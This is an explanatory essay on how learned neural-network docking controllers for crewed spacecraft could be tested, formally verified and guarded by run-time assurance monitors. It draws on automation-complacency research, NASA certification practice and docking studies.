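Psychologists have long known that people are bad at watching for infrequent signals. Norman Mackworth (1948) had observers watch a pointer that moved round a blank dial in small jumps, once a second, and press a key whenever it made a double jump, which happened 12 times in 20 minutes. Observers missed about 15 percent of the double jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter after that.

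In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper about industrial plants and aircraft, Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then leave people to handle whatever the designers could not automate. Operators who rarely control the process by hand lose the skill, yet they are called on only when conditions are unusual and require more skill than normal. They also lack the feel for the current state of the process that they would have if they had been controlling it.

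Bainbridge also asked how operators can judge when a computer's decision is wrong if engineers chose the computer because it makes better decisions than they do. This question fits learned controllers closely. She concluded that the most successful automation, which seldom needs help, may require the greatest investment in training people.

*Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports an experiment in which volunteers steered and managed fuel in a simple flight simulation while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and corrected most faults. The volunteers had to catch the faults it missed. The automation was equally reliable throughout for some volunteers and alternated between good and poor every ten minutes for the rest. Those with the steady automation caught about 33 percent of its failures, compared with 82 percent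 for the other group.

The volunteers did very well with either kind of automation when watching the gauges was their only job. That is encouraging for dockings, because a programme can keep other work away from the crew during the last 20 metres. It would not make a docking controller less reliable to keep astronauts alert, but it could simulate failures often enough to stop them from expecting perfect behaviour.

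Some flying skills also seem to decay more than others. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) reports a test of 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying levels of automation. The pilots still flew fairly well by hand, even those who said they seldom practised. They had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without the map display, working out the next step and recognising failed instruments. The sample was small, but it suggests that crews preparing to take over a docking need less practice at flying smooth approaches by hand, as a pilot would for a Cooper-Harper rating, than at noticing and understanding problems.

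More recent evidence on skill loss comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system for spotting growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without the AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before its introduction and 22.4 percent of 648 patients afterwards. The doctors seem to have become worse at finding growths themselves within about three months. The study was not randomised, though, so differences between the two groups of patients or a heavier workload may account for some of the drop.

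Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 office and professional workers about 936 times they had used generative AI. People with more confidence in the AI reported thinking less critically about its output, and people with more confidence in themselves reported thinking more critically about it. Self-reports are weak evidence of how people act in an emergency, but the pattern agrees with the laboratory results.

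None of these experiments tested astronauts at a docking display. A space programme could do so fairly easily by having crews supervise a long run of normal simulated dockings, inserting a subtle steering error without warning, and recording how far the capsule travels before somebody acts. The run needs to be long so that crews come to expect the controller to be right, as they would from real dockings. If an error occurs once in a thousand approaches, a person who supervises ten dockings in a career has about a 99 percent chance of never seeing one.

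### When nothing has broken

On Starliner and Progress MS-33, a component failed and somebody knew about it before the takeover began. But a learned controller can issue a dangerous command while every thruster, sensor and processor is working. If it steered smoothly towards a reflection, an alarm for broken parts would not go off. DART came close to this, since its software ran as written and detected no danger.

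The crew might also have trouble with the second step. If an antenna sticks, they can look up what else depends on it. But if a network steers the spacecraft left, they may be unable to tell whether this is a mistake or a reasonable correction for something they haven't noticed, and no engineer could explain it to them within 20 seconds.

Crews don't need an explanation of a learned controller's behavior to recognize when a docking is going wrong. A docking has a visible path, a known target and a published range of acceptable speeds. A person can see that the capsule has left its corridor without knowing anything about the network, much as a passenger can see that a car has crossed into the wrong lane.

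Suppose the corridor is a cone that opens 10 degrees to each side of the docking axis, so its edge is 3.5 metres from the axis at a distance of 20 metres from the port. A capsule starts on the axis at that distance, closing at 0.1 metres per second and drifting sideways at 1 centimetre per second. It crosses the edge after 128 seconds, when it is 7.2 metres from the port and 1.3 metres off the axis. The crew then have 72 seconds before it reaches the station and need only five to stop it, so they can brake first and leave the diagnosis to the engineers.

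The reply works best for slow errors like this one. It requires the crew to have a picture and a distance reading that do not come through the network, and to follow the rule even when the controller has been right many times before. In this example, an attentive pilot would probably object long before the capsule reached the edge, but a less confident one might wait to see whether the network corrected itself. Agreeing on a firm boundary in advance reduces that hesitation.

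A trained network may also fly safely in a way that looks odd to a pilot. If the corridor is too narrow, the crew will keep stopping good approaches and may come to ignore the boundary. Designers could avoid this by rewarding the network during training for staying near the path pilots expect, even if that uses more propellant. Real errors would then be easier to see.

Close to the port, an automatic monitor is a better safeguard than a person. People are more useful farther out and at the stopping points, where the capsule can wait while they assess the situation and question the plan. They may also decide, as on Starliner, that the prescribed retreat is the more dangerous choice.

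## What tests and proofs can show

Crews and monitors can stop some bad approaches, but no space agency would want a controller that often depended on them. NASA therefore needs evidence of how rarely a controller fails before certifying it. Engineers can test the controller in flight or in a simulator, or try to prove mathematically what it will do. They can run the same tests on a neural network as on conventional software, but a reviewer learns less when the network passes, because nobody can read the network's rule to judge how it would behave between the tested cases.

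### The evidence behind Dragon's docking

NASA's requirements for commercial crew vehicles come with matching verifications, each of which names a method and says what counts as success. SpaceX had to plan the verifications, carry them out and give NASA the evidence. NASA describes four methods:

- Inspection means checking drawings, data and other documents.
- Analysis means calculating or simulating the result with a model that engineers have checked against real data.
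- Demonstration means watching the system do its job, without precise measurements.
- Test means measuring its performance with instruments.

Many requirements need more than one verification method. To verify that the capsule detects critical faults, engineers first work out which faults are critical. They then simulate each one with the flight software running on representative hardware, and confirm that the capsule raises an alarm. To verify that people can override the automation, someone must override each automated task on a list, except where doing so would cause a catastrophe.

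| Evidence | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement-by-requirement checks | A design that breaks a stated requirement | A hazard nobody wrote a requirement for |
| Simulations with randomly varied conditions | Failures caused by ordinary variation in sensors, thrusters and the capsule's mass | Anything the simulator leaves out |
| Flight computers connected to a simulator | Timing errors, and software that mishandles a failed part | Errors in the simulated physics or sensors |
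| Cargo flights | Problems with real sensors and thrusters during the rendezvous | Problems in the last ten metres |
| Demo-1 | Problems in a complete automatic docking | Rare faults, and problems that involve a crew |
| Demo-2 | Problems in a complete mission with a crew | Rare faults |

In a test with flight computers "in the loop", a simulator sends the computers artificial sensor readings and calculates how the capsule would respond to their commands. NASA requires these simulators to be realistic enough that the equipment under test works as it would with the real hardware. These tests can catch errors that a simulation on an ordinary computer would miss, such as a command that arrives a tenth of a second late.

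The test also has to run long enough. John Mulholland, who managed Boeing's Starliner programme, said in 2020 that the company had tested the first flight's software in separate segments because a full run from launch to docking would have taken more than 25 hours. A longer run with the rocket's software could have exposed the clock error that kept Starliner from reaching the station. A learned controller would need tests of the whole approach, since a small steering error early on could lead it into a state that no shorter test had included.

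The programme tested people and procedures too. In June 2019, NASA and SpaceX held a virtual dress rehearsal of the Demo-2 docking, one of a series of joint simulations in which the teams also practised solving problems. NASA's *First Flight of the Commercial Crew Era Builds on Earlier Successes* describes Demo-2 as an end-to-end test, from launch to splashdown, and the last flight test before certification.

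A certifying authority also has to look at the results. NASA's Office of Inspector General found that NASA had not used its limited contractual rights to obtain Boeing's flight simulator training data, and so had not fully analysed the simulation failures. An agency buying a learned controller should secure access to the simulator, the training records and the failed runs before it signs the contract.

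### Thousands of simulated approaches

The main statistical evidence for docking comes from Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer runs the same mission many times under randomly varied conditions. One run might have a slightly heavy capsule and a weak thruster, and the next might have a distance sensor that reads a little high. NASA requires a success rate of 99.73 percent, with at least 90 percent confidence, for the journey from launch to docking, and the same for the repeat attempts after 90 minutes and 24 hours.

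If every run succeeds, 852 runs are enough to show with 90 percent confidence that the capsule's success rate is at least 99.73 percent. A capsule with a true success rate of exactly 99.73 percent would have only a 10 percent chance of completing that many without a failure. If one run fails, the engineers need about 1,440 runs in total.

This pass mark still allows about one failure in 370 runs. That rate would be far too high for collisions, but a run can fail just because the capsule arrived at the wrong angle or speed, and a real capsule could back away and try again. The launch-to-docking simulation leaves out equipment failures, which engineers cover in separate analyses and tests. The pass marks are public, but SpaceX has not published how far Crew Dragon exceeded them.

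*Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (Mandal, Amir and colleagues, 2024) used this kind of simulation to compare docking networks, with 4,000 approaches for each network. The simulated spacecraft moved in two dimensions and had to stay below a speed limit that was lower near the target.

| Neurons in each hidden layer | Approaches that obeyed the speed limit | Approaches that docked |
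|---|---|---|
| 4, 4 | 100% | 10% |
| 8, 8 | 11% | 100% |
| 16, 16 | 30% | 100% |
| 32, 32 | 5% | 100% |
| 64, 64 | 100% | 100% |
| 64, 64, 64, 64 | 100% | 99% |
| 200, 200 | 92% | 100% |

The 32-neuron network would have passed a test that counted only dockings, but it nearly always broke the speed limit. The smallest network was perfectly safe but seldom docked. Size did not reliably predict safety, since the largest network broke the limit more often than one with a third as many neurons per layer. These results are a good reason to test each finished network, and to test safety separately from docking success.

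### Why 1 in 200 is a calculated risk

NASA limits the mean risk of losing the crew to 1 in 200 per mission. This limit covers everything from boarding the capsule before launch to leaving it after landing, including 210 days at the station. Launch and return together may account for no more than 1 in 500. Docking has no separate limit, so if a design reached both limits, docking, undocking and the months in between would share the remaining risk of about 1 in 333.

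The word "mean" matters because analysts do not know the risk exactly. Suppose they think the true figure is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100. The mean is then about 1 in 182, and the design exceeds the limit. A designer can therefore meet the limit by reducing the uncertainty as well as by making the capsule safer.

The limit also excludes any credit for operational controls by the station, such as inspecting the capsule's heat shield for damage. NASA made this change in 2015 so that the limit would reflect how well the design itself withstands micrometeoroids and orbital debris. Inspections may therefore make the actual risk lower than the figure in the certification.

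To calculate the risk, analysts list the sequences of events that could kill the crew and estimate the probability of each step. For instance, a set of thrusters might fail once in 1,000 approaches, its backup once in 100 of those cases, and the retreat once in ten of the cases where both have failed. If those estimates already allow for causes that could make several steps fail together, the sequence has a probability of one in a million. The analysts then add up the probabilities of all the sequences.

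Some of the inputs come from tests of parts, but others are assumptions. For example, NASA had not finished its plans for rescuing a crew whose capsule could not return to Earth, so it told analysts to assume a rescue mission would be 97 to 99 percent effective. The calculation is useful for comparing designs and finding weak points, but its result is only as accurate as the list of sequences and the numbers in it.

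A learned controller would add a risk that is unusually hard to estimate, which is that it commands something dangerous while all the equipment works. A valve maker can draw on the failure records of similar valves, but a new network has no such record. If designers gave the network one percent of the total allowance, or 1 in 20,000 per mission, they would need more than flights to show that it met this limit.

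### What a clean flight record proves

If the risk of loss on each flight is p, the chance of n flights without a loss is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5 percent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation is good when n is large. It assumes that the flights are independent and that all of them carry the same risk.

| Flights without a loss | 95% upper bound on the risk per flight |
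|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 600 | 0.5%, or 1 in 200 |

The first row matches the number of Crew Dragon dockings before certification, and the second matches the inspector general's count of 12 crewed missions by June 2026. That count appears to leave out SpaceX's private flights, but adding those and any later missions would make little difference, since even 20 flights without a failure would lower the upper bound on the risk only to 14 percent. The first 12 missions flew at a rate of about two a year, and at that rate it would take about 300 years to reach 600.

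Crew Dragon could easily complete twelve flights without a loss even if it were much more dangerous than NASA believes. If the true risk were 1 in 20 per flight, ten times the limit, the chance of doing so would be 54 percent. At the limit of 1 in 200, it would be 94 percent.

Engineers learn much more from a flight when they measure more than whether the crew survived. Capsules that touch the port 2 centimetres and 9 centimetres off centre may both count as successes, but the second may have come close to failing. Engineers can also compare the measured path, thruster use and sensor errors with the simulator's predictions. If these match on flight after flight, they have good reason to trust thousands of simulated approaches under similar conditions.

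### Testing for one failure in a billion

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center explained in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) why testing cannot establish the reliability that designers often want from such software. Their example is a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission, which would run for about ten billion hours on average before it failed. Testers with one copy would wait more than a million years for the first failure, and with 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years. One failure would still be too few for a good estimate.

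Butler and Finelli examined whether programmers could shorten testing by fixing each fault and projecting the improvement forward. They used data from an experimental program that failed on 98 percent of inputs after the first repair and 0.08 percent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs a second.

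Statistical testing still has a use. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends it for validating software at the standard's most demanding safety level. The standard also recognises that testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

Docking is easier to test than an airliner's flight controls, which run for millions of hours a year. A space programme needs to know the risk for only a handful of dockings, and a simulator can run much faster than real time. By the 3/n rule, 60,000 simulated approaches without a dangerous command would support the limit of 1 in 20,000, and three million would support a limit of one in a million. If each approach took five seconds to simulate, 1,000 computers could run all three million in just over four hours.

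The number of runs is therefore not the main obstacle to testing a docking network. More runs cannot reveal a problem that the simulator leaves out, such as the glare of a low sun on the port. After some point, money is better spent on checking the simulator against real flights than on running it again.

### Tracing requirements and covering code

NASA uses two other kinds of software evidence, which depend on the code rather than on statistics. The first is traceability between requirements, code and tests. For its more important classes of software, NASA also requires links to the system's hazards and recorded defects, so that engineers can see which hazard a defect might affect.

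Code coverage measures how much of a program the tests have executed. A gap can point to a missing requirement, which NASA's *SWE-189* lists as one possible cause. In that case, the program does something that nobody asked for in writing, so no test exercises it.

NASA's *SWE-219* requires safety-critical software to have complete modified condition/decision coverage, a strict measure of testing. Tests must produce every outcome of every decision and show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For example, if a program orders a retreat when the capsule is within 20 metres of the port and closing too fast, three tests are enough to cover that decision.

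| Within 20 metres? | Too fast? | Retreat? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No | Yes | No |
| Yes | No | No |

The first two rows show that distance matters, and the first and third show that speed does. The saving grows with the number of conditions. Ten conditions have 1,024 combinations, but as few as 11 tests may satisfy the measure. NASA introduced this rule in a later edition of its software requirements than the one it cited for Crew Dragon, so the rule is not evidence of how SpaceX tested the capsule.

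Engineers can learn almost nothing about a neural network from this coverage measure. The program that runs Oestreich and colleagues' network repeatedly multiplies, adds and applies a nonlinear function, with hardly any decisions, so a single simulated approach could execute every line. If all 19,000 weights were replaced with random numbers, coverage would still be 100 percent, even though the capsule might fly into the station.

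Testing every internal state of the network instead would be impractical. In many networks, each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise, so it is effectively either on or off. A network with 40 such neurons has up to 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, combinations of on and off. Even testing each combination once would not be enough, because different inputs can produce the same combination but different outputs.

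Coverage is still useful for the conventional software around the network. The monitor, the hand controls and the program that turns commands into thruster firings contain decisions that engineers can trace and test in the usual way, which is a good reason to keep those functions out of the network.

### When the conditions or the network change

A test result can become unreliable even if the controller has not changed, because the conditions in use may differ from those the network was trained on. This difference is called distribution shift. For example, a docking network might have to handle a heavier capsule, a worn thruster or a new module that reflects sunlight into its camera.

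The simplest protection is to record the range of each measurement in training and check that flight stays within it, but this check can miss unfamiliar combinations of measurements. Suppose the training approaches slowed from 0.3 metres per second at 200 metres to 0.07 at five metres. A capsule five metres out and closing at 0.3 metres per second would pass the check for both distance and speed, yet the network may never have trained on anything like this state, in which the crew would badly need the controller to brake.

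Designers can reduce the problem by training on a much wider range of conditions than they expect, including bad starting states and failed thrusters. This works best for changes they can foresee. It also makes the task harder to learn, so the network may fly ordinary approaches less well.

In its software handbook, NASA advises engineers who reuse conventional safety-critical software to compare its old role with its new one and check whether different interfaces or operating conditions could expose a flaw. The same comparison would suit a docking network proposed for another port or capsule.

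Retraining is a harder problem because it can change behaviour that has already passed its tests. A sensible rule would make recertification depend on what has changed.

| Change | Evidence that should still hold | What engineers should repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Same weights on a new computer | Simulations of the network's decisions, if the outputs match | Timing tests and a comparison of outputs |
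| Same weights in new conditions | Results for the old conditions | Simulations and proofs that cover the new ones |
| New weights | Separate tests of the monitor, hand controls and hardware | All tests and proofs of the network's behaviour, and of the whole system together |
| Weights that keep changing in flight | Separate tests of the monitor, hand controls and hardware | More than anyone could finish before launch |

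The last row is a strong argument for freezing the network before certification. Engineers can still use data from real dockings to retrain it on the ground, then submit the new version for approval.

Engineers should restart their test statistics after even a small retraining. If a network fails on run 50,000 of 60,000 and they retrain it until it passes that case, they can't count the earlier 49,999 runs as successes for the new network, because a different network flew them. They also shouldn't keep relying on the same 60,000 starting conditions, because after enough rounds of correction the network may fit those cases well and still fail on new ones. Engineers should therefore keep some test conditions secret from the people who train the network.

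Repeating the tests need not be slow, because the simulated approaches can run overnight and hardware tests can focus on the interfaces with the network. Requiring new approval would be much less burdensome if the programme had planned for it from the start.

### Proving what a network will do

Formal verification can cover every state in a range, including those that no test has sampled. For a neural network, it works in three steps:

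1. Engineers state the range of inputs, for example every distance between 5 and 10 metres.
2. A program called a verifier works out the range of values each neuron can produce, layer by layer.
3. The verifier compares the possible outputs with the required property. It either proves that the property always holds, finds an input that breaks it, or runs out of time.

A network with two hidden neurons is small enough to check by hand. Let d be the distance to the port in metres and v the closing speed in centimetres per second. The weights are only for illustration.

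first neuron = max(0, v − d)

second neuron = max(0, 8 − d)

braking = first neuron − second neuron

Engineers want to prove that the braking command, measured in millimetres per second squared, is always above zero when the capsule is 5 to 10 metres out and closing at 12 to 20 centimetres per second.

The smallest value of v − d is 12 − 10 = 2, and the largest is 20 − 5 = 15, so the first neuron's output is between 2 and 15. The value of 8 − d is between −2 and 3, so the second neuron's output is between 0 and 3. Subtracting the largest second output from the smallest first output gives a lower bound on braking of 2 − 3 = −1, so the verifier has not yet proved the property.

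The verifier hasn't found a counterexample either. The value −1 combines the first neuron's output at 10 metres with the second neuron's output at 5 metres, and the capsule cannot be at both distances at once. The verifier can remove this error by splitting the range at 8 metres, where the second neuron switches off.

| Distance | First neuron | Second neuron | Lower bound on braking |
|---|---|---|---|
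| 5 to 8 m | 4 to 15 | 0 to 3 | 1 |
| 8 to 10 m | 2 to 12 | 0 | 2 |

Braking is above zero in both halves, which proves the property for every distance and speed in the range. A stricter property requiring braking of at least 3 would fail. The verifier could return the counterexample of 10 metres and 12 centimetres per second, where the network commands only 2.

So far the proof assumes perfect sensors. Suppose that the distance reading can be wrong by 1 metre and the speed reading by 2 centimetres per second. A capsule 10 metres out and closing at 12 centimetres per second could then appear to be 11 metres out and closing at 10. The first and second neurons both give zero, and the capsule does not brake. If the errors are no more than half a metre and 1 centimetre per second, the lowest possible command is 0.5 and the property still holds. The engineers have therefore learned how accurate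 the sensors need to be, which may be as useful as the proof.

Splitting also makes large networks hard to verify, because in the worst case each neuron doubles the number of cases. The general problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method avoids this kind of growth in every case. Good verifiers rule out most combinations early, so many practical problems take far less time than the worst case.

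### From one advisory to a whole flight

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft, is the field's best-known early example. Its table of recommended turns took up more than two gigabytes, and researchers compressed an early version of the table into 45 small neural networks. Each had 300 hidden neurons, took in five measurements of the two aircraft's positions and motion, and scored five possible advisories.

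Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues (2017) presented a verifier, Reluplex, and used it on these networks. One property was that a network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Reluplex proved this for the networks they checked. It also found counterexamples to some other properties. Some proofs took more than a day.

These proofs were correct, but they covered only single advisories and did not establish that an aircraft following one advisory after another would avoid a collision. Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran (2022) studied sequences of advisories in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe*. They made favourable assumptions, including perfect sensors, an instant response and an intruder flying straight, and still found cases in which the aircraft collided.

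A docking controller needs the broader kind of proof because each command changes the state on which the next command is based. The obvious method is to link one copy of the network for each time step and verify the whole chain. The networks in the 4,000-run tests usually needed at least 50 steps to dock, so verifying even a small network this way would be a very large problem.

### Proofs for docking controllers

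In *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (2024), Mandal, Newell and colleagues first tried to verify an existing docking network with two layers of 256 neurons. Verification was slow, and the verifier found counterexamples in many regions. From one starting point about 70 centimetres away, the network steered steadily away from the target and turned back only after many steps. A tester who checked only the final result might have counted that as a successful docking.

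The researchers then redesigned the controller to make it easier to verify. They cut each layer to 20 neurons, reduced the starting distance in training from 150 metres to 5, and changed the reward so that the network would fly more directly. These changes made verification easier and also made the controller's behaviour more sensible, as the retrained network went almost straight to the target from the same starting point.

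Mandal and colleagues divided positions up to 25 metres away along each axis, with speeds up to 0.2 metres per second along each, into 71 regions. They proved that in every region either the distance or the speed would decrease within 12 steps. Speed can't keep decreasing forever, so the spacecraft must at some point move closer. This does not prove that it arrives, because it might later move away again. They left proving arrival to future work. Other methods, which tried to calculate every state the spacecraft could reach, failed on this problem.

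The study that ran the 4,000 simulated approaches got further by training a second network, called a certificate, alongside the controller. The certificate gives each state a number, and the verifier checks three conditions:

- Every permitted starting state has a value of 1 or less.
- Every unsafe state has a value slightly above 1.
- From any state with a value of 1 or less, each step either lowers the value by a fixed minimum or reaches the goal.

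A spacecraft that starts with a value at or below 1 can therefore never enter an unsafe state, because its value would have to rise. It must also reach the goal eventually, because the value has a lower limit and cannot keep falling. The verifier only has to check one step from every state, so it does not need 50 copies of the network.

When the verifier finds a counterexample, Mandal and colleagues add similar states to the training data, retrain both networks and check again. With a single certificate, this worked only for starting positions within 3 metres of the target along each axis. They extended the range to 11 metres by using five controllers in sequence, each with its own certificate. The process took about 5.7 hours, which is fast enough to repeat whenever the controllers change.

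The proof guarantees that the spacecraft obeys the speed limit and eventually arrives, but a real docking would require stronger versions of both guarantees. Near the target, the speed limit is about 0.2 metres per second, nearly three times Crew Dragon's planned average over the last 20 metres. The goal is a square 70 centimetres wide, while docking rings have to line up much more closely. The proof also sets no useful deadline. The certificate's value must fall by at least one ten-millionth per step, so going from 1 to 0 could take ten million steps, and a real spacecraft would run out of propellant long before then.

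The proof also depends on a simple model, in which the spacecraft has a mass of exactly 12 kilograms, moves in two dimensions and does not rotate. Its thrusters deliver exactly what the controller commands, and its position and speed readings are perfect. Engineers could allow for errors by checking a range of masses, thrusts and readings, as in the two-neuron example, but every added range makes the proof harder. The proof would still not cover a stuck thruster unless they included that as well.

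The number of measurements may be a bigger obstacle than the number of neurons. These controllers take four measurements, and dividing each into ten intervals gives 10,000 regions. A spacecraft that moves and rotates in three dimensions has twelve measurements, which gives a trillion regions. Oestreich and colleagues' docking network also uses neurons with smooth response curves instead of simple on-off ones, which are harder for some verifiers to handle.

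Verifiers have become much faster since the ACAS Xu work. By 2025, α,β-CROWN, which has repeatedly won the field's annual competition, could handle some networks with millions of parameters, according to its developers. But those results mostly concern small changes to a single input, such as slight noise in a photograph. Proving that a controller will behave safely throughout an approach, from every starting state, is still practical only for much smaller problems. A written control law remains far easier to verify, which is a good reason to use one for the backup.

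Camera images are hard to cover in a proof, and more computing power will not solve this problem. Engineers can define every distance between 5 and 10 metres with two numbers, but they have no comparable definition of every image that shows a docking port in sunlight, in shadow or through a smudged lens. To get a useful proof, a designer can have separate software estimate the capsule's position from the images and give the learned controller only those estimates. The proof can then allow for position errors up to a stated size, while tests with real images have to show how often the errors are larger.

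## Monitoring a learned controller and replacing its commands

Proving what a neural network will do is practical only for small problems, but engineers can get some of the same protection from run-time assurance, which puts a simpler program between the network and the thrusters. This program checks each command and replaces any that would take the spacecraft past a safety limit. Engineers can then leave the network largely unexplained and concentrate on proving a few things about the checking program. The method works only if that program has good measurements, acts early enough and enforces the right limits.

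### A controller, a monitor and a backup

A spacecraft with run-time assurance repeats these steps throughout an approach, typically once a second or faster:

1. The learned controller takes in the measurements and proposes a command, such as a push towards the port.
2. A monitor predicts where that command would take the spacecraft, and checks whether the spacecraft could still stay within its limits afterwards.
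3. If the command passes the check, it goes to the thrusters unchanged.
4. If it fails, the thrusters receive a safe command instead. This may come from a simpler backup controller, or it may be the original command with the smallest correction that makes it safe.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) explains that the monitor ignores how the main controller arrives at its commands. The main controller could be a network, a written control law or a person. Engineers therefore don't have to verify the monitor again when they retrain the network. Hobbs and colleagues don't treat the monitor as a substitute for some confidence in the controller, though. If the monitor had to step in on every approach, the capsule might be safe but seldom reach the station.

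The idea comes from the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s so that engineers could try out new control software on a running system. A complex controller runs the system while it behaves well, and a simple one that engineers fully understand takes over when it doesn't. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Sha, 2001) gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its main flight controller used control laws written for the new aircraft, and its backup used older laws from the 747.

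### Pulling up without the pilot

The US Air Force has used a monitor of this kind in its F-16 fighters since 2014. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled level and pulled up, and compares that path with a stored terrain map. If the path comes too close to the ground, the software flies the recovery itself.

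In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, flying nearby, radioed the student to recover as the aircraft passed 12,500, 11,000 and 9,000 feet. Around the third call, Auto GCAS levelled the wings and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The instructor had noticed the problem, understood it and chosen the right response, but could not move the student's controls.

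The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which helped develop the system, reports in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* that it has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. AFRL attributes 75 percent of F-16 deaths to pilots flying a working aircraft into the ground, and estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 percent of such crashes. The saves are good evidence that an automatic takeover can work in a real emergency, but they can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because the count leaves out any crashes the system failed to prevent and any unnecessary recoveries.

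Auto GCAS is an automated backup for a human pilot, the reverse of the arrangement on Crew Dragon. Its task is also simpler than docking in one respect, because an aircraft should never touch the ground except when landing, and the monitor can treat any other contact as a failure. A capsule has to touch the station, so its monitor must allow contact at the right place and speed and prevent all other contact.

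### Which states are safe

A monitor has to check whether the spacecraft can stay within its limits, as well as whether it is within them now. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't hit anything yet but can't be stopped in time. They distinguish the allowed states, in which the system is currently within its limits, from the safe set, which contains only states from which the controller can keep it within them from then on.

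For a capsule moving straight towards the port, suppose that d is the distance in metres, v is the closing speed and a is the strongest braking available. Stopping takes v²/2a metres, so a simple measure of the safety margin is

h = d − v²/2a

The safe set contains every state in which h is zero or more. With braking of 0.02 metres per second squared, a capsule 5 metres from the port and closing at 0.4 metres per second has a margin of 1 metre. At 0.5 metres per second the margin is −1.25 metres, so the capsule will hit the port even if it starts braking immediately.

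A monitor that waits until the margin reaches zero has to brake as hard as it can. A control barrier function lets it intervene more gradually. This is a measure of the margin, h, for which the spacecraft always has at least one command available that satisfies

dh/dt ≥ −αh

Here dh/dt is the rate at which the margin changes, and α is a positive number that the engineers choose. The margin may shrink, but the allowed rate of shrinkage falls as the margin gets smaller, reaching zero at the edge of the safe set. If α is 0.1 per second, for example, the margin can shrink by at most about 10 percent each second, so it never reaches zero.

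To correct a command as little as possible, the computer solves a small optimisation problem:

minimise ‖u − u*‖² such that dh/dt ≥ −αh

where u* is the learned controller's command and u is the command that goes to the thrusters. If u* already satisfies the condition, the answer is u* itself and the spacecraft carries on as if there were no monitor.

In *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking*, Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues (2021) built four monitors for a simulated docking by combining two ways of judging safety with two ways of responding.

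| How the monitor judges safety | Response: switch to a backup | Response: correct the command |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit: a formula defines the safe set | Use the backup if the next state would be outside the set | Make the smallest change that satisfies the barrier condition |
| Implicit: a simulation predicts what the backup would do from here | Use the backup if it could not keep the spacecraft safe after the next step | Make the smallest change that keeps the backup's predicted path safe |

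A formula needs little computing, but it can be hard to find for a complicated spacecraft or so cautious that it rules out useful manoeuvres. A simulation needs no formula, but it takes more time and checks only a limited number of points over a limited period. Switching to a backup controller is simpler than making small corrections, but small corrections disturb the flight less and, when they use a formula, need no backup controller.

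Dunlap and colleagues chose a parking orbit as the backup. A spacecraft can follow this closed path around the target without fuel, so a crew or ground team could spend hours working out what went wrong. This works well at long range, but a capsule a few metres from the port has no room to enter such an orbit and needs a controlled stop or retreat first.

### A speed limit for docking

Research on learned docking controllers often uses a speed limit that falls as the spacecraft approaches the target:

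v ≤ v₀ + v₁d

The constant v₀ is the highest speed allowed at the target, and v₁ is how much that limit rises with each metre of distance. Dunlap and colleagues set v₀ to 0.2 metres per second and v₁ to 4n, where n is the target's orbital rate, here 0.001027 radians per second. A later study by some of the same researchers, *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022), used the same v₀ but set v₁ to 2n.

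| Distance from the target | Limit with v₁ = 2n | Limit with v₁ = 4n |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 0.405 m/s | 0.611 m/s |
| 10 m | 0.221 m/s | 0.241 m/s |

The factor of two may reflect the shape of the parking orbits. At its closest point to the target, a spacecraft on a parking orbit in the target's orbital plane moves at 2n times its distance from the target, so a limit with a slope of 2n just permits that orbit. A parking orbit that also moves out of the plane is faster at that point and needs a steeper limit.

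To turn the speed limit into a barrier function, engineers can define the margin as h = v₀ + v₁d − v, the amount by which the spacecraft is under the limit. As the spacecraft moves closer, the limit falls at a rate of v₁v. If b is the braking, the barrier condition becomes

b ≥ v₁v − αh

The table applies this to a spacecraft 100 metres from the station along its line of travel, with v₁ = 2n and α = 0.1 per second.

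| Closing speed | Margin below the limit | Proposed command | Command sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 m/s | 0.105 m/s | Accelerate at 0.005 m/s² | The same |
| 0.30 m/s | 0.105 m/s | Accelerate at 0.02 m/s² | Accelerate at 0.0099 m/s² |
| 0.40 m/s | 0.005 m/s | Accelerate at 0.005 m/s² | Brake at 0.0003 m/s² |

In the last row, the spacecraft is still under the limit, but the monitor already replaces the network's command to accelerate towards the target with slight braking. It does so without any information about why the network commanded the acceleration.

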